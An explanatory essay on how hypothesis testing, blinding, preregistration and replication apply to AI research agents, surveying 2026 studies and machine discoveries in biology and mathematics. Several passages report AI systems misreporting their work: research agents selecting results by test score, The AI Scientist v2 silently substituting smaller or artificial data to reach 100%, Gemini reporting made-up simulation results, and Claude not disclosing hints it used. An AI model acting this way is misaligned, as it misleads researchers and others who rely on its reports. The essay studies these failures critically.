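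If the coin lands heads with probability θ, the probability of the result is 220 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³ under the first plan and 55 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³ under the second. The constants 220 and 55 cancel when a Bayesian compares hypotheses. If she initially thought the fair coin and the 80% coin equally likely, she now gives the 80% coin a probability of 81% under either plan.

Statisticians who follow Neyman and Pearson reply that a significance test is a policy for making many decisions. A researcher who fixes her plans in advance and always uses the 0.05 threshold will reject at most 5% of the true null hypotheses (hypotheses that there is no effect) she tests, whatever anyone's priors are. If she checks the p-value as the data come in and stops when she likes the result, she loses this guarantee. Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated in 1969 that checking five times at equal intervals raises the error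 rate to about 14%, and checking twenty times to about 25%.

Bayesian methods give some protection against experimenters who keep collecting data until they get the result they want. Suppose an experimenter tests whether a coin is fair or lands heads 80% of the time. If it is fair, the chance that the evidence will ever favour the 80% hypothesis by 20 to 1 is at most 1 in 20, however long she keeps tossing. But this limit holds only if she chose the rival hypothesis before she saw the data, and other people may not accept her prior.

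A machine that draws conclusions only for itself could therefore manage without p-values. Someone who relies on results from thousands of AI research agents, however, has good reason to care about their long-run error rate. She can't inspect their priors, but she can give them data with no real effect and count how often they report one. The error rate is especially important because, as King notes, a machine can examine millions of variables. If a million of them have no effect, a threshold of 0.05 will produce about 50,000 false discoveries.

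An advance plan is also no help if it uses the wrong test. *Fisher-R1* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 425 hypothesis-testing tasks on real scientific data. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 noticed a few extreme points in a dataset but still fitted a straight line, and those points produced a highly significant slope. A test based on ranks found no significant relationship. The model's error was its choice of method, not cheating or forgetting.

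### Who needs to be blind?

Blinding guards against the effects of expectations. In 1963, Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode asked students to train rats to run a maze. They told some students that their rats came from a clever strain and others that theirs came from a dull one. The rats were all ordinary, but the supposedly clever ones performed better, probably because the students handled them differently.

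A robot with no expectations about which rats are clever wouldn't have this effect. King agrees that automation can reduce the experimenter's bias, but adds that bias can still enter through the choice of samples, instruments and measures of success. Drug trials also blind the patients, because people who think they have received a real drug may report feeling better. That problem comes from the patients, so even an impartial machine would have to blind them.

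Language models aren't perfectly impartial. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran et al., 2026) cites evidence that models can adjust their conclusions to what they think the researcher prefers. Models have also learned norms against this. In 2026, Samuel Asher and colleagues ran 640 analysis sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex, using data from four published studies that had found no effect. Both models refused an explicit request for significant results and called it misconduct. But a hint about the hoped-for answer is harder to recognise than an explicit request.

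A model should be easier to blind than a person. A researcher who has seen which group received the drug can't choose to forget it, but someone using a model can start a fresh copy, label the groups A and B, and leave the hypothesis out of the instructions.

### Analyses that nobody reports

In preregistration, researchers publish their hypothesis and analysis plan before collecting data. This makes it harder to try many analyses and report only the one that worked. If a treatment does nothing, twenty independent tests at the 0.05 threshold have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result.

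Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large trials funded by the US heart institute from before and after registration became a requirement. They reported in 2015 that 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit on their main measure, compared with 2 of the 25 published afterwards. Other changes may have contributed to the drop, such as better standard care for patients in the comparison groups.

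An investigator with a perfect memory, working alone, wouldn't need to preregister, because it would remember that it had run twenty tests and could allow for that. Other people would know this only if it gave them a complete record.

AI makes it easier to try many analyses and report only the one that gives the desired result. Social scientists often use language models to label texts, for example as friendly or hostile, and then test whether two groups of texts differ. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) looked at cases in which there was no real difference. In 94.4% of them, at least one of the tested combinations of model and prompt produced a significant result. A dishonest researcher could report only that combination, but the figure doesn't measure how often models produce false results without such selection. The paper's findings suggest registering every combination in advance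 and reporting all of them.

However, a researcher can secretly run an available model before registering her analysis. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes committing to an analysis that will use a model nobody has released yet. The researcher then can't know which prompt will give the answer she wants, although she might guess well if the next model behaves much like the current one.

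Honest analysts can also reach different conclusions from the same data. In a project published in 2018, 29 teams analysed whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine didn't. Bertran and colleagues ran a similar exercise with AI analysts, giving each the same dataset and hypothesis. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), which summarises the study, the AI analysts' results varied about as much as those of human teams. Changing the model or the persona in its instructions shifted the conclusions, even among analyses that an AI reviewer judged sound. About 86% of the reports passed that review, so someone who wanted a particular answer could have chosen from many analyses judged sound.

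### Research agents that select by test score

Selective reporting can also happen when nobody wants a particular answer. Machine learning researchers train a program on one set of data, compare versions of it on a second set (the validation data), and measure the final version on a third (the test data). If they use the test data to choose the version, its score will be misleadingly high. For example, if ten programs guess at random on 100 yes-or-no questions, the best of them will score nearly 58% on average, even though random guessing averages 50%.

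Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested whether two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, make this mistake. They invented a task in which a program has to work out a hidden rule about sequences of coloured shapes, so the systems' language models couldn't have memorised the answers. From each of 20 projects per system, they took five candidate studies that ranked the same on training, validation and test data, and asked the system to choose among them. They also had it choose with the test scores reversed, so that the best candidate on the training and validation data had the worst test score. Each system chose 200 times with the original scores and 200 times with the reversed ones.

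| Candidate chosen, ranked by training and validation scores | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory: best | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory: worst | 1% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2: best | 82% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2: worst | 0% | 49% |

If the systems had ignored the test scores, reversing them would have made no difference. It's reasonable to distrust a program that does well in training and badly on the test, so the choices weren't foolish in themselves. But a system that has used the test scores to choose a program needs fresh data to find out how good that program is.

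Luo and colleagues also checked for a cruder form of cheating, training a program on the test answers. They changed 20% or 30% of those answers at random, so a program that hadn't been trained on them should score at most about 80% or 70%. They ran each system twenty times and found no training on the test answers. The AI Scientist v2 did report 100% in three runs, but in those runs it had replaced the data with a smaller or artificial set, which its papers sometimes didn't mention.

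The selection problem came from the design of the two systems. Each has a component that scores finished experiments and decides which to pursue, and the designers let it see the test results. They could fix this by hiding those results until the end. But any process that generates many candidates and keeps the highest-scoring ones will favour errors that happen to raise the score, whether the selection is driven by researchers' ambition or done by software. Training a model to produce research that looks successful could have the same effect, which would be harder for a designer to find and remove.

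Both systems also had biases that a random draw would have prevented, so Savage's point about imperfect people applies to them too. Luo and colleagues asked them to pick four of 20 datasets for testing a method. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, although the order was random. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best previous score on each dataset, 47% of its choices came from the easiest group, compared with 18% when it couldn't.

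### When a thousand checkers share one blind spot

Replication protects against chance findings. In 2015, a large collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies, 97 of which had originally reported significant results. Only 36% of the replications were significant. Selective reporting probably explains part of the difference, but chance would cause some false findings even if every researcher were honest.

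Any mind that learns from noisy samples has this problem. It can sometimes run one larger experiment instead of relying on a second team. But more data won't correct an error that affects every measurement, such as one caused by a badly calibrated instrument. King says agreement between methods that fail in different ways is stronger evidence than the same result repeated by a single automated pipeline.

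This is a reason to doubt that many copies of one model could simply replace a scientific community. If three checkers each miss 10% of false claims and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only 0.1%. But if half of each checker's misses come from a blind spot they all share, at least 5% of false claims will get past them, however many copies are added. King calls the danger the "industrialisation of error", since one faulty model or dataset could spread the same mistake through thousands of results.

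Human scientists share blind spots too, because they read the same textbooks. But they differ in training, temperament and loyalties, and some would enjoy proving a colleague wrong. King recommends building such differences into groups of AI scientists by giving them different priors, training data and methods, and by including critics whose job is to disagree. Using models from several companies may not create enough variety, since leading models from four providers have converged on similar hypotheses.

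Peer review brings in expertise that the investigators lack and helps readers choose which papers to spend their limited time on, but it's unreliable at catching errors. In a 2008 study, Sara Schroter and colleagues inserted nine major errors into each paper they sent to reviewers for the medical journal BMJ, and the reviewers found about three per paper on average. A machine that had mastered every relevant field would need less outside expertise, but it would still benefit from a reviewer with different blind spots.

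Machines could also review more than the paper. Luo and colleagues gave an AI auditor research projects produced by the two systems. Half of the projects had a flaw of a specified kind, and the researchers had inserted some of these flaws themselves. The auditor was right about 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, no better than chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the code and the full record of the work. The evidence of a flaw was often in material too long for most reviewers to read, which supports King's view that the paper is a concession to human readers.

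But people deciding whether to take a drug or build a bridge can't read thousands of pages of logs either. They would have to rely on the auditor, which wrongly reported a flaw in 30% of the sound projects even with the full record. Before trusting it, they would want to know how it performs on projects whose flaws are already known, preferably ones that another team selected at random and the auditor has never seen.

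## Do today's AI research agents test hypotheses?

Blinding, preregistration and review can improve a test only if an investigator runs one. Several studies from 2026 examined whether AI research agents test their hypotheses, and whether they revise them when results contradict them.

### Reading the agents' records

Martiño Ríos-García, Nawaf Alampara and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*. They built research tasks in eight scientific domains and tested agents on them in more than 25,000 runs. Some tasks mainly required the agent to carry out a procedure, such as simulating how a material melts. Others required it to identify something unknown by gathering evidence. In one, the agent had to find out which metal ions were in a limited amount of solution by adding reagents, measuring acidity or doing flame tests. In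 another, it had to work out the layout of a hidden electrical circuit by measuring the resistance between pairs of points.

Each agent consisted of a language model (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120b) and a scaffold, the software that gives the model its instructions, runs the tools it selects and returns the results. The researchers tried two scaffolds, and the choice between them accounted for only 1.5% of the variation in success that their statistical analysis explained, compared with 41.4% for the models' reasoning ability, which they measured with separate questions. The best agents came close to full marks on some procedural tasks, but none reached 60% on the hardest versions of the ion task or of a task in which the agent identifies a molecule from its spectra.

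To find out how the agents reached their answers, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 analyze 626 records in which agents had written out their reasoning. The model labeled the steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments and so on, then linked related steps, such as a hypothesis and the test that addressed it, or a result and the judgment that used it. A hypothesis with no link to a test counted as an untested claim, and a result with no link to a later step counted as ignored evidence.

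By this method, 53% of the records contained an untested claim, and in 68% the agent ignored evidence. In 71%, the agent never revised a hypothesis. It revised one in response to contrary evidence in only 26%, and checked one with several independent tests in only 7%.

In one record, Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed that an unknown compound was an isopropyl ester, which has a group with six matching hydrogen atoms. A simulated spectrum showed all six, but the measured spectrum showed only three. Claude wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester" but still submitted that compound as its answer, reasoning that simulations can have errors. But the six hydrogens follow from the structure Claude proposed, so a simulation error could not explain the mismatch.

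The researchers concluded that the agents didn't adapt their reasoning to the problem. Ignored evidence became less common as tasks demanded more detective work, falling from 82% of records for procedural tasks to 60% for detective tasks. But untested claims were more common than average in the detective tasks, at 63%. When the researchers inserted the first steps of an earlier successful run into an agent's history on these tasks, its success rate didn't improve. It rose only when they inserted nearly the whole run.

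### What the percentages leave out

In these figures, a record counts as containing ignored evidence if the agent left at least one result unused. If an agent overlooks one result in twenty at random and collects 22 results in a run, the chance that it overlooks at least one is 1 − 0.95²², or about 68%. Agents that collect more evidence therefore tend to look worse on this measure. That may be why Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most successful of the three models and the one that used its tools most, had the highest rate.

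| Share of records with at least one case | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored evidence | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Untested claim | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| Revision prompted by contrary evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Contradiction left unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |

The 26% figure for revisions is a share of all the records, including those in which nothing contradicted the agent's hypothesis, so agents didn't necessarily ignore contradictory evidence in the other 74%. The last two rows of the table better show how agents handled contradictions. Claude's records were nearly twice as likely to contain a revision as an unresolved contradiction, while in GPT-4o's records the two were about equally common.

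The labelling probably overstates the failures. Claude was instructed to leave out any link it was unsure about, and evidence counts as ignored, or a claim as untested, when a link is missing. Claude also worked through each record 20 messages at a time, so it could miss a link between an early result and a much later conclusion. Three experts checked 25 records and agreed with 95.7% of Claude's labels. However, they were reviewing labels Claude had already made, so they could easily have overlooked links it had left out.

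The agents may also have lost some evidence before they could use it, because the scaffold cut earlier tool results to 100 characters when a conversation became too long for the model. Ríos-García and colleagues say that a human practitioner would adapt to the task, but they compare the agents only with each other and not with human chemists, who also record some measurements they never use.

Written reasoning may not show how a model reached its answer, either. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answers into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time. A research agent might likewise use a result without saying so, or describe a test that made no difference to its conclusion.

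The study is good evidence that these agents often left issues unresolved, and the ester example shows that some of their mistakes were serious. It provides less evidence about how often such mistakes happen, and little about the best models of late 2026. The version of GPT-4o in the study dates from August 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025.

### Can models update their beliefs when asked?

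*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) used two games to test the narrower question of whether language models can do Bayesian updating on request.

The first was 20 Questions, in which the model tried to identify one of 40 animals by asking yes-or-no questions. After each answer, it rated how well every animal on its current list fitted the answers so far. There is no official probability that someone thinking of a dog will say yes to "Does it swim?", so the researchers checked the model against its own estimates. If it gives a dog a 0.8 chance of a yes to that question and a 0.9 chance of a yes to "Is it bigger than a cat?", it should rate the dog's fit to two yeses at 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. This tests whether the model's estimates are consistent with each other, but not whether they are accurate.

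The second game, ProteinWorld, has correct answers. The researchers generated five fictional worlds, each with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, with invented names. They told the model how probable each result was for each class. The model then chose experiments to identify a mystery protein, and after each result it estimated the probability of each class. In the simple version, a formula gives the correct probabilities. In the hard version, no formula exists, so a player has to approximate the probabilities, for example by simulating many random cases.

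The error measure penalises ruling out a possibility too early. If two classes are equally probable but the model gives them probabilities of 99% and 1%, its error is about 2.3 bits. If the correct probabilities are 99% and 1% but the model gives each class 50%, its error is only about 0.9 bits.

Models that had to answer without first reasoning did badly at both games. By the end, they assigned the right answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian player did. Some of the weaker models almost never identified the animal.

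Reasoning closed most of the gap between the models and the ideal player. Google's Gemma-4-31B matched the ideal player in the simple version of ProteinWorld, and in 20 Questions it remained mostly consistent for up to ten answers. In the hard version of ProteinWorld, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation without prompting, but it couldn't run one and sometimes reported made-up results. Once the researchers let it run code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal player.

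The models were much less consistent across separate chats than within one. If a model gives an event a 60% chance of happening in one chat and a 50% chance of not happening in another, it should be willing to pay $1.10 for two bets that together return exactly $1. Filbry and colleagues tried to construct guaranteed losses like this from models' forecasts. When the forecasts came from separate chats, they succeeded in more than half of the scenarios for nearly every model and type of inconsistency. When a model gave all its forecasts in one chat, they succeeded in only 10% of scenarios for Gemini and about 3% for Gemma. This could be a problem for research systems that divide a project among many copies of a model, because the copies may have inconsistent beliefs.

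### Knowing how to test and thinking to do it

The two studies can both be right. ProteinWorld gave the model a complete list of hypotheses, told it how to interpret every result and asked for its probabilities each time. The agents in the larger study had a goal and some tools, and nobody asked them what they believed. Newer models and better tools may explain part of the difference, but people show a similar gap between ability and habit. In Wason's number task, students did much better when Tweney changed the instructions slightly.

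*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) found much the same in language models. The study adapted Wason's task using new rules. A model might be given −9, 55, −71, which fits at least four rules: all the numbers are odd, the middle one is the largest, the signs are mixed, and at least one number is a multiple of three. The model could then test up to 45 sets of its own to find the researchers' rule, stating its current guess each time.

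The researchers also tried two kinds of advice that help people. One was to take a feature of the previous set and try its opposite. The other was Tweney's version, in which the player looks for both a DAX rule and a MED rule. The table averages the results separately for models that reason before answering and models that answer immediately. Three models can do either, so they appear in both rows.

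| Share of hidden rules found | No advice | Try opposites | DAX and MED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five models answering immediately | 19% | 25% | 13% |
| Six models reasoning first | 42% | 55% | 57% |

Both kinds of advice clearly helped the models that reasoned first. The two-rule version seems to have confused some of the models that answered immediately.

Among the models that reasoned, those that more often tested sets contradicting their guess tended to find more rules. But reasoning didn't make models do this more. When the researchers switched on reasoning in Qwen3-32B, its success rate rose from 33% to 41%, but its tests of contradictory sets fell from one for every two sets that fitted its guess to about one for every seven. Reasoning probably improved its guesses, and a model with good guesses can succeed without trying hard to refute them.

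*FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) uses a similar game with categories of meaning instead of numbers. Of the 12 models tested, the reasoning models generally did better, but none came close to the best possible performance.

Training can make the habit last longer. Jhaveri and colleagues trained models on examples of play that followed the advice, so that the models no longer needed to be given it. These models also did better on a different puzzle, where the player must work out which objects set off a machine, as in the children's bead experiments.

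### A protocol that requires updating

Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, built belief updating into an agent's software. Under their Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, the agent must give each hypothesis it proposes a probability, which it can change only by attaching evidence. It can mark a hypothesis as supported once the probability reaches 0.8, or as refuted once it falls to 0.2. The researchers gave the agent problems in materials science, such as finding which crystal structures a particular computer model of atoms predicts for a family of compounds, and why.

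With the protocol, an agent using GPT-5.5 repeatedly revised its explanations. For one family of compounds, it proposed an explanation with a confidence of 0.50 and lowered that to 0.14 as evidence came in. It then proposed a refined version at 0.58, lowered that to 0.18, and began looking for a different kind of explanation. For comparison, the researchers ran an ordinary planning agent with the same model and computational tools on one of the problems. It spent 83% of its research steps on tests and none on updating its beliefs.

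The zero may partly reflect how updates were recorded. The first agent had a tool that recorded each update automatically, while the planning agent's updates would show up only if it wrote them out, so it may have made some that weren't counted. The comparison included only three runs of each agent, and it describes how they worked but doesn't show that the protocol led to better answers.

An agent can also follow such a protocol without testing its ideas rigorously. This agent decided for itself whether its evidence was trustworthy, and it never overturned a hypothesis it had initially rated above 0.7. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that it may not have tested the hypotheses it rated highly severely enough. The hypotheses it formed by merging earlier ones had an average starting probability of 0.81, which was already high enough to count as supported.

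Weaker models used the protocol less. On one problem, GPT-5.5 produced an average of 14.7 hypotheses per run, compared with 4.0 for GPT-4.1. In one run, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran calculations, but never connected the results to any of the hypotheses.

### Six days on an open question

Agents can also give up a hypothesis too easily. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two AI papers that were not yet public. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data entering a model that works with tables have changed in character. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then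 reviewed the agents' papers as if they were conference submissions and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents tested hypotheses. Their initial ideas resembled those of the human researchers, they ran hundreds of experiments, and they abandoned attractive claims that failed. After an AI reviewer rejected its draft, the personas agent ran a controlled experiment comparing its method with a rival that had the same training budget. The result overturned the paper's main claim. Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and code and found no sign of hidden or misrepresented results.

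However, many of the tests were too weak to justify giving up an idea. The agents often used small datasets, some of which they had made up. In the project on tables, the agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could help. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

A small test can miss a real improvement. Suppose a new method beats an old one on 60% of problems, and a researcher will accept it only if its lead is significant at the 0.05 level. If she tests both methods on 20 problems, the new one needs at least 15 wins, and she will miss its real advantage about 87% of the time. With 200 problems, she will miss it about 14% of the time. An agent that treats a non-significant result on 20 problems as a refutation is following Popper's advice to give up refuted ideas, but it will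 discard many good ones.

The agents also settled on an approach too soon. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 budget unspent, even though their instructions encouraged them to use it. AI reviewers raised many of the same objections that the human reviewers later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments.

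Two projects are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approaches. But a further run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold, produced nearly all of the same problems, so they weren't limited to one model.

### Who chose the method?

Some systems test or compare hypotheses because their designers built those steps into the software. Google's Co-Scientist, as King describes it, uses several agents to generate, debate, rank and refine biomedical hypotheses. It follows these steps whether or not the underlying model would have done so by itself, so its behaviour is mostly evidence of what its designers consider good research. Takahara and Mizoguchi say that it ranks hypotheses by argument, without giving them probabilities that experiments can raise or lower. Their own protocol also specifies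 in advance how an agent must handle hypotheses, as the robot Adam's software did.

The agents in the six-day projects had more freedom, but they were still instructed to explore before writing and to send drafts to reviewers. The agents that solved chemistry and circuit puzzles are a better guide to what models do without such instructions. These agents formed hypotheses and tested many of them, though unreliably.

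But those models may have learned the method from the human writing they were trained on, which included textbooks on the scientific method and reports of experiments. Their use of hypothesis testing is therefore weak evidence that intelligence leads to it.

Human writing might explain some of their failures too. Published papers usually present the hypothesis that survived and omit most of those the researchers dropped. A model that learned research from papers would therefore get many examples of hypotheses and tests but few of researchers changing their minds. Ríos-García and colleagues found roughly the same pattern in the agents' records. The explanation is speculative, but researchers could investigate it by training models on laboratory notebooks and comparing how often they revise their ideas.

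When models are rewarded for correct answers, it is harder to tell which methods they copied from people. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained on mathematics and programming problems by rewarding correct answers, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. As training continued, the model wrote longer answers and went back over its steps more often, which suggests that checking was useful. But R1-Zero started from a model trained on human text, and later that year Zichen Liu and colleagues found that this starting model already sometimes checked its own work. The rewards may therefore only have strengthened behaviour it had learned from human text.

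A method learned by imitation can still work in new situations. In 2023, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues trained agents to imitate recordings of an expert that first experimented and then used what it had learned to pursue a goal. The agents couldn't act for themselves during training. When they later could, they experimented successfully with variables they had never seen, and discovered causal links that were absent from the recordings. Language models may also have learned, by imitation, a way of experimenting that works in new situations.

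### Learning to experiment without reading about it

An agent trained without human text or expert examples can't be copying either. In 2019, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues at DeepMind trained a neural network on small artificial systems of variables that affected each other, with different causal links in each system. The network could first gather information by intervening on a variable and seeing how the others responded. The researchers then forced one variable to a new value, and the network picked a variable and earned a larger reward the higher that variable's value was. Nobody showed it which interventions to make, but it learned to choose informative ones because they helped it earn more.

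This supports the usefulness reading much better than anything a language model does. But the researchers began each problem with a stage set aside for gathering information, so experimenting didn't reduce the network's reward. The network therefore had to learn which experiments to run, but didn't have to discover that they were worth running.

In 2023, DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team used rewards to train an agent in a simulated three-dimensional world where combining two objects could produce a new one. The rules differed from task to task, and the agent often couldn't see them. It had several attempts at each task, and trying out objects left less time to earn rewards. It still learned to try combinations in early attempts and use the results in later ones.

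The team's term for this, "hypothesis-driven exploration", may be too generous. An agent that tries one pair of objects after another until something works is doing much the same thing as the man who swaps lamp parts. To check whether the agent is testing hypotheses, researchers could let it find a combination that fails, then give it a new goal for which that failure is a useful clue. An agent that had been testing a hypothesis should be able to use the clue without repeating the experiment.

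## What other methods have machines used to make discoveries?

Most AI research agents follow steps that people designed or wrote about, so they are weak evidence about whether a machine could make discoveries without hypotheses. Other machines have made discoveries in biology and mathematics by methods that look much less like the textbook scientific method. To tell whether these methods avoid hypothesis testing, we need to know where each machine's candidate answers come from, what scores them, and how it gets its next data.

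### Two robots, two kinds of search

Biologists knew that yeast carries out certain chemical reactions, but not which genes code for the enzymes responsible. To find these genes, the robot Adam looked for yeast genes that resembled genes for similar enzymes in other species. Each match gave it a hypothesis of the form "this gene codes for that enzyme". To test a hypothesis, Adam grew a strain of yeast without the gene, added chemicals related to the enzyme's reaction, and compared the strain's growth with that of ordinary yeast.

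Adam also had to choose which experiment to run next. In a 2004 trial, its designers compared three ways of choosing. One weighed each experiment's cost against how well it would separate the remaining hypotheses. Always running the cheapest experiment cost about three times as much as this method for the same accuracy, and choosing at random cost about a hundred times as much. In 2009 they reported that Adam had tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and found evidence for 12 that previously had none.

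Eve searches a library of chemical compounds for possible drugs. In its malaria tests, one strain of yeast depends on the parasite's version of an enzyme and another on the human version. A promising compound slows the growth of the first strain but not the second. Eve fits a statistical model that predicts a compound's effect from its chemical structure, uses the model to choose the next compounds to test, and updates the model with the results. King describes this as closed-loop optimisation.

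Suppose Eve predicts that one compound will slow the parasite strain's growth by 60%, give or take 2 percentage points, and that another will slow it by 50%, give or take 30. A search for the strongest compound should probably try the second, because it might slow growth by as much as 80%. Adam would choose whichever experiment best distinguished between its hypotheses, even if the yeast was likely to grow badly either way.

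Eve still tests hypotheses in a broad sense. When a compound fails, Eve lowers its predictions for structurally similar compounds, so it draws a conclusion from the failure, unlike the man who swaps lamp parts. But its hypotheses are about which compounds work, and it can succeed without a hypothesis about why they do.

### AlphaFold and other people's experiments

AlphaFold 2 predicts how a protein's chain of amino acids will fold, without choosing any experiments. One of its main clues comes from evolution. If the 10th and 45th amino acids tend to change together across related species, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one has to suit the other. DeepMind trained the network on about 170,000 protein shapes that laboratories had measured, adjusting its parameters to reduce its prediction errors.

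The clearest test of AlphaFold was a competition called CASP. Every two years, the organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published, and teams predict the shapes. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 scored a median of 92.4 out of 100. The organisers considered a score of about 90 comparable to a laboratory measurement.

CASP tested the hypothesis that AlphaFold could predict shapes it had never seen. The people running the test held that hypothesis, and nothing in the network had to represent it. AlphaFold's predictions can also become hypotheses for other people. The public database now contains more than 200 million predictions, according to King, and laboratories have measured only a tiny fraction of those proteins. In 2023, Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared some predictions with X-ray data, found that even very confident ones were sometimes wrong in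 places, and recommended treating the predictions as hypotheses. AlphaFold gives a confidence score for each part of a shape, which can indicate where a measurement would be useful, but somebody else has to make it.

### Breeding programs

Evolutionary algorithms start with a population of candidates, change them, combine parts of different ones, and keep the best. *VERaiPHY* (2026), a guide to machine learning in physics, says researchers often use these algorithms to search for formulas. In 2023, Google DeepMind introduced FunSearch, in which a language model changes and combines the candidates.

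One of its problems generalises the card game Set. The ordinary game has 81 cards. Each card has four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature has three possible values. Three cards form a set if, for every feature, they are all alike or all different. A player can lay out 20 cards that contain no set, but not 21. With eight features there are 6,561 cards, and nobody knows the largest number a player could lay out without a set. The record was 496 until FunSearch found a way to lay out 512.

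FunSearch looked for a short program that would rank all the cards, rather than looking for the cards directly. A fixed procedure went down the ranking and kept every card that didn't complete a set, and the number of cards it kept was the program's score. FunSearch gave the language model some high-scoring programs, prompted it for a better one, scored the result, and repeated this about a million times.

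In 2025, DeepMind's AlphaEvolve applied the same idea to longer programs. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the standard method from 1969.

Each program is a guess, and its score counts for or against it. But FunSearch learns little from a program that keeps only 300 cards, because its language model is shown only programs that scored well. This is closer to swapping a lamp's parts until it works than to testing hypotheses, although the language model is much better than chance at choosing what to try next. The search works because a computer can score a program quickly and exactly. If each score took ten years of clinical trials, a search that discarded its failures would take far too long to be useful.

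People later used the results to form hypotheses. When the researchers read a program FunSearch had written for a related problem, they noticed an unexpected symmetry in its solution. They restricted the search to symmetrical solutions and found a better one.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can settle questions by proof, without collecting data, but they still test hypotheses along the way. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, says that all the "non-trivial" zeros of a certain function lie on one line, which would limit how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* describes how Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian checked trillions of these zeros by computer. A single zero off the line would have refuted the hypothesis, but checking more zeros could never prove it. The related Mertens conjecture held in every case anyone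 had checked, but in 1985 Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved that it must fail somewhere.

A machine can write a candidate proof and then translate it into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts cover 372 families of results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

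Much of this work still needs checking. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), only about 42% of the main results have a version in Lean. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that an OpenAI representative told Retraction Watch the company had published about half of the results without full verification. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one of them and revised 14 others. A proof without a Lean version is therefore still a hypothesis in one respect, because it claims that every step is valid and reviewers test that claim by looking for a step that isn't.

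Lean removes most of this doubt, but the computer may still have proved the wrong thing. In Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, since these have no negatives. Someone who overlooks this may prove a slightly different theorem than she intended. A related problem arose with the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a written proof and a Lean proof that smooth motion can break down under these equations. Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the two proofs don't match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean proof probably does solve the problem, in which case the model may have found two different proofs.

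Some reviewers no longer try to follow a machine's proof and check only that it proves the right statement. In November 2026, five physicists accepted OpenAI's proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. They confirmed that about a million lines of Lean code addressed the right problem, but said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written version, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

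The same month, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof has 17 million lines of Lean, and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several checking programs. A person reading one line per second without sleeping would need more than six months to finish it. Anyone trained in Lean could follow any single line, and mathematicians had long expected the hypothesis to be true, but people may lack an overview of why the proof works.

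### Can enough data replace theory?

In 2008 Chris Anderson, then editor of *Wired*, argued that huge datasets were making the scientific method obsolete. He wrote that scientists had needed models because correlations could mislead them, but that with enough data, "Correlation is enough." He pointed out that Google could rank web pages by their links without knowing why one page was better than another. He also quoted Peter Norvig, Google's research director, as saying that people could increasingly succeed without models. Norvig replied that he hadn't said this and didn't believe it.

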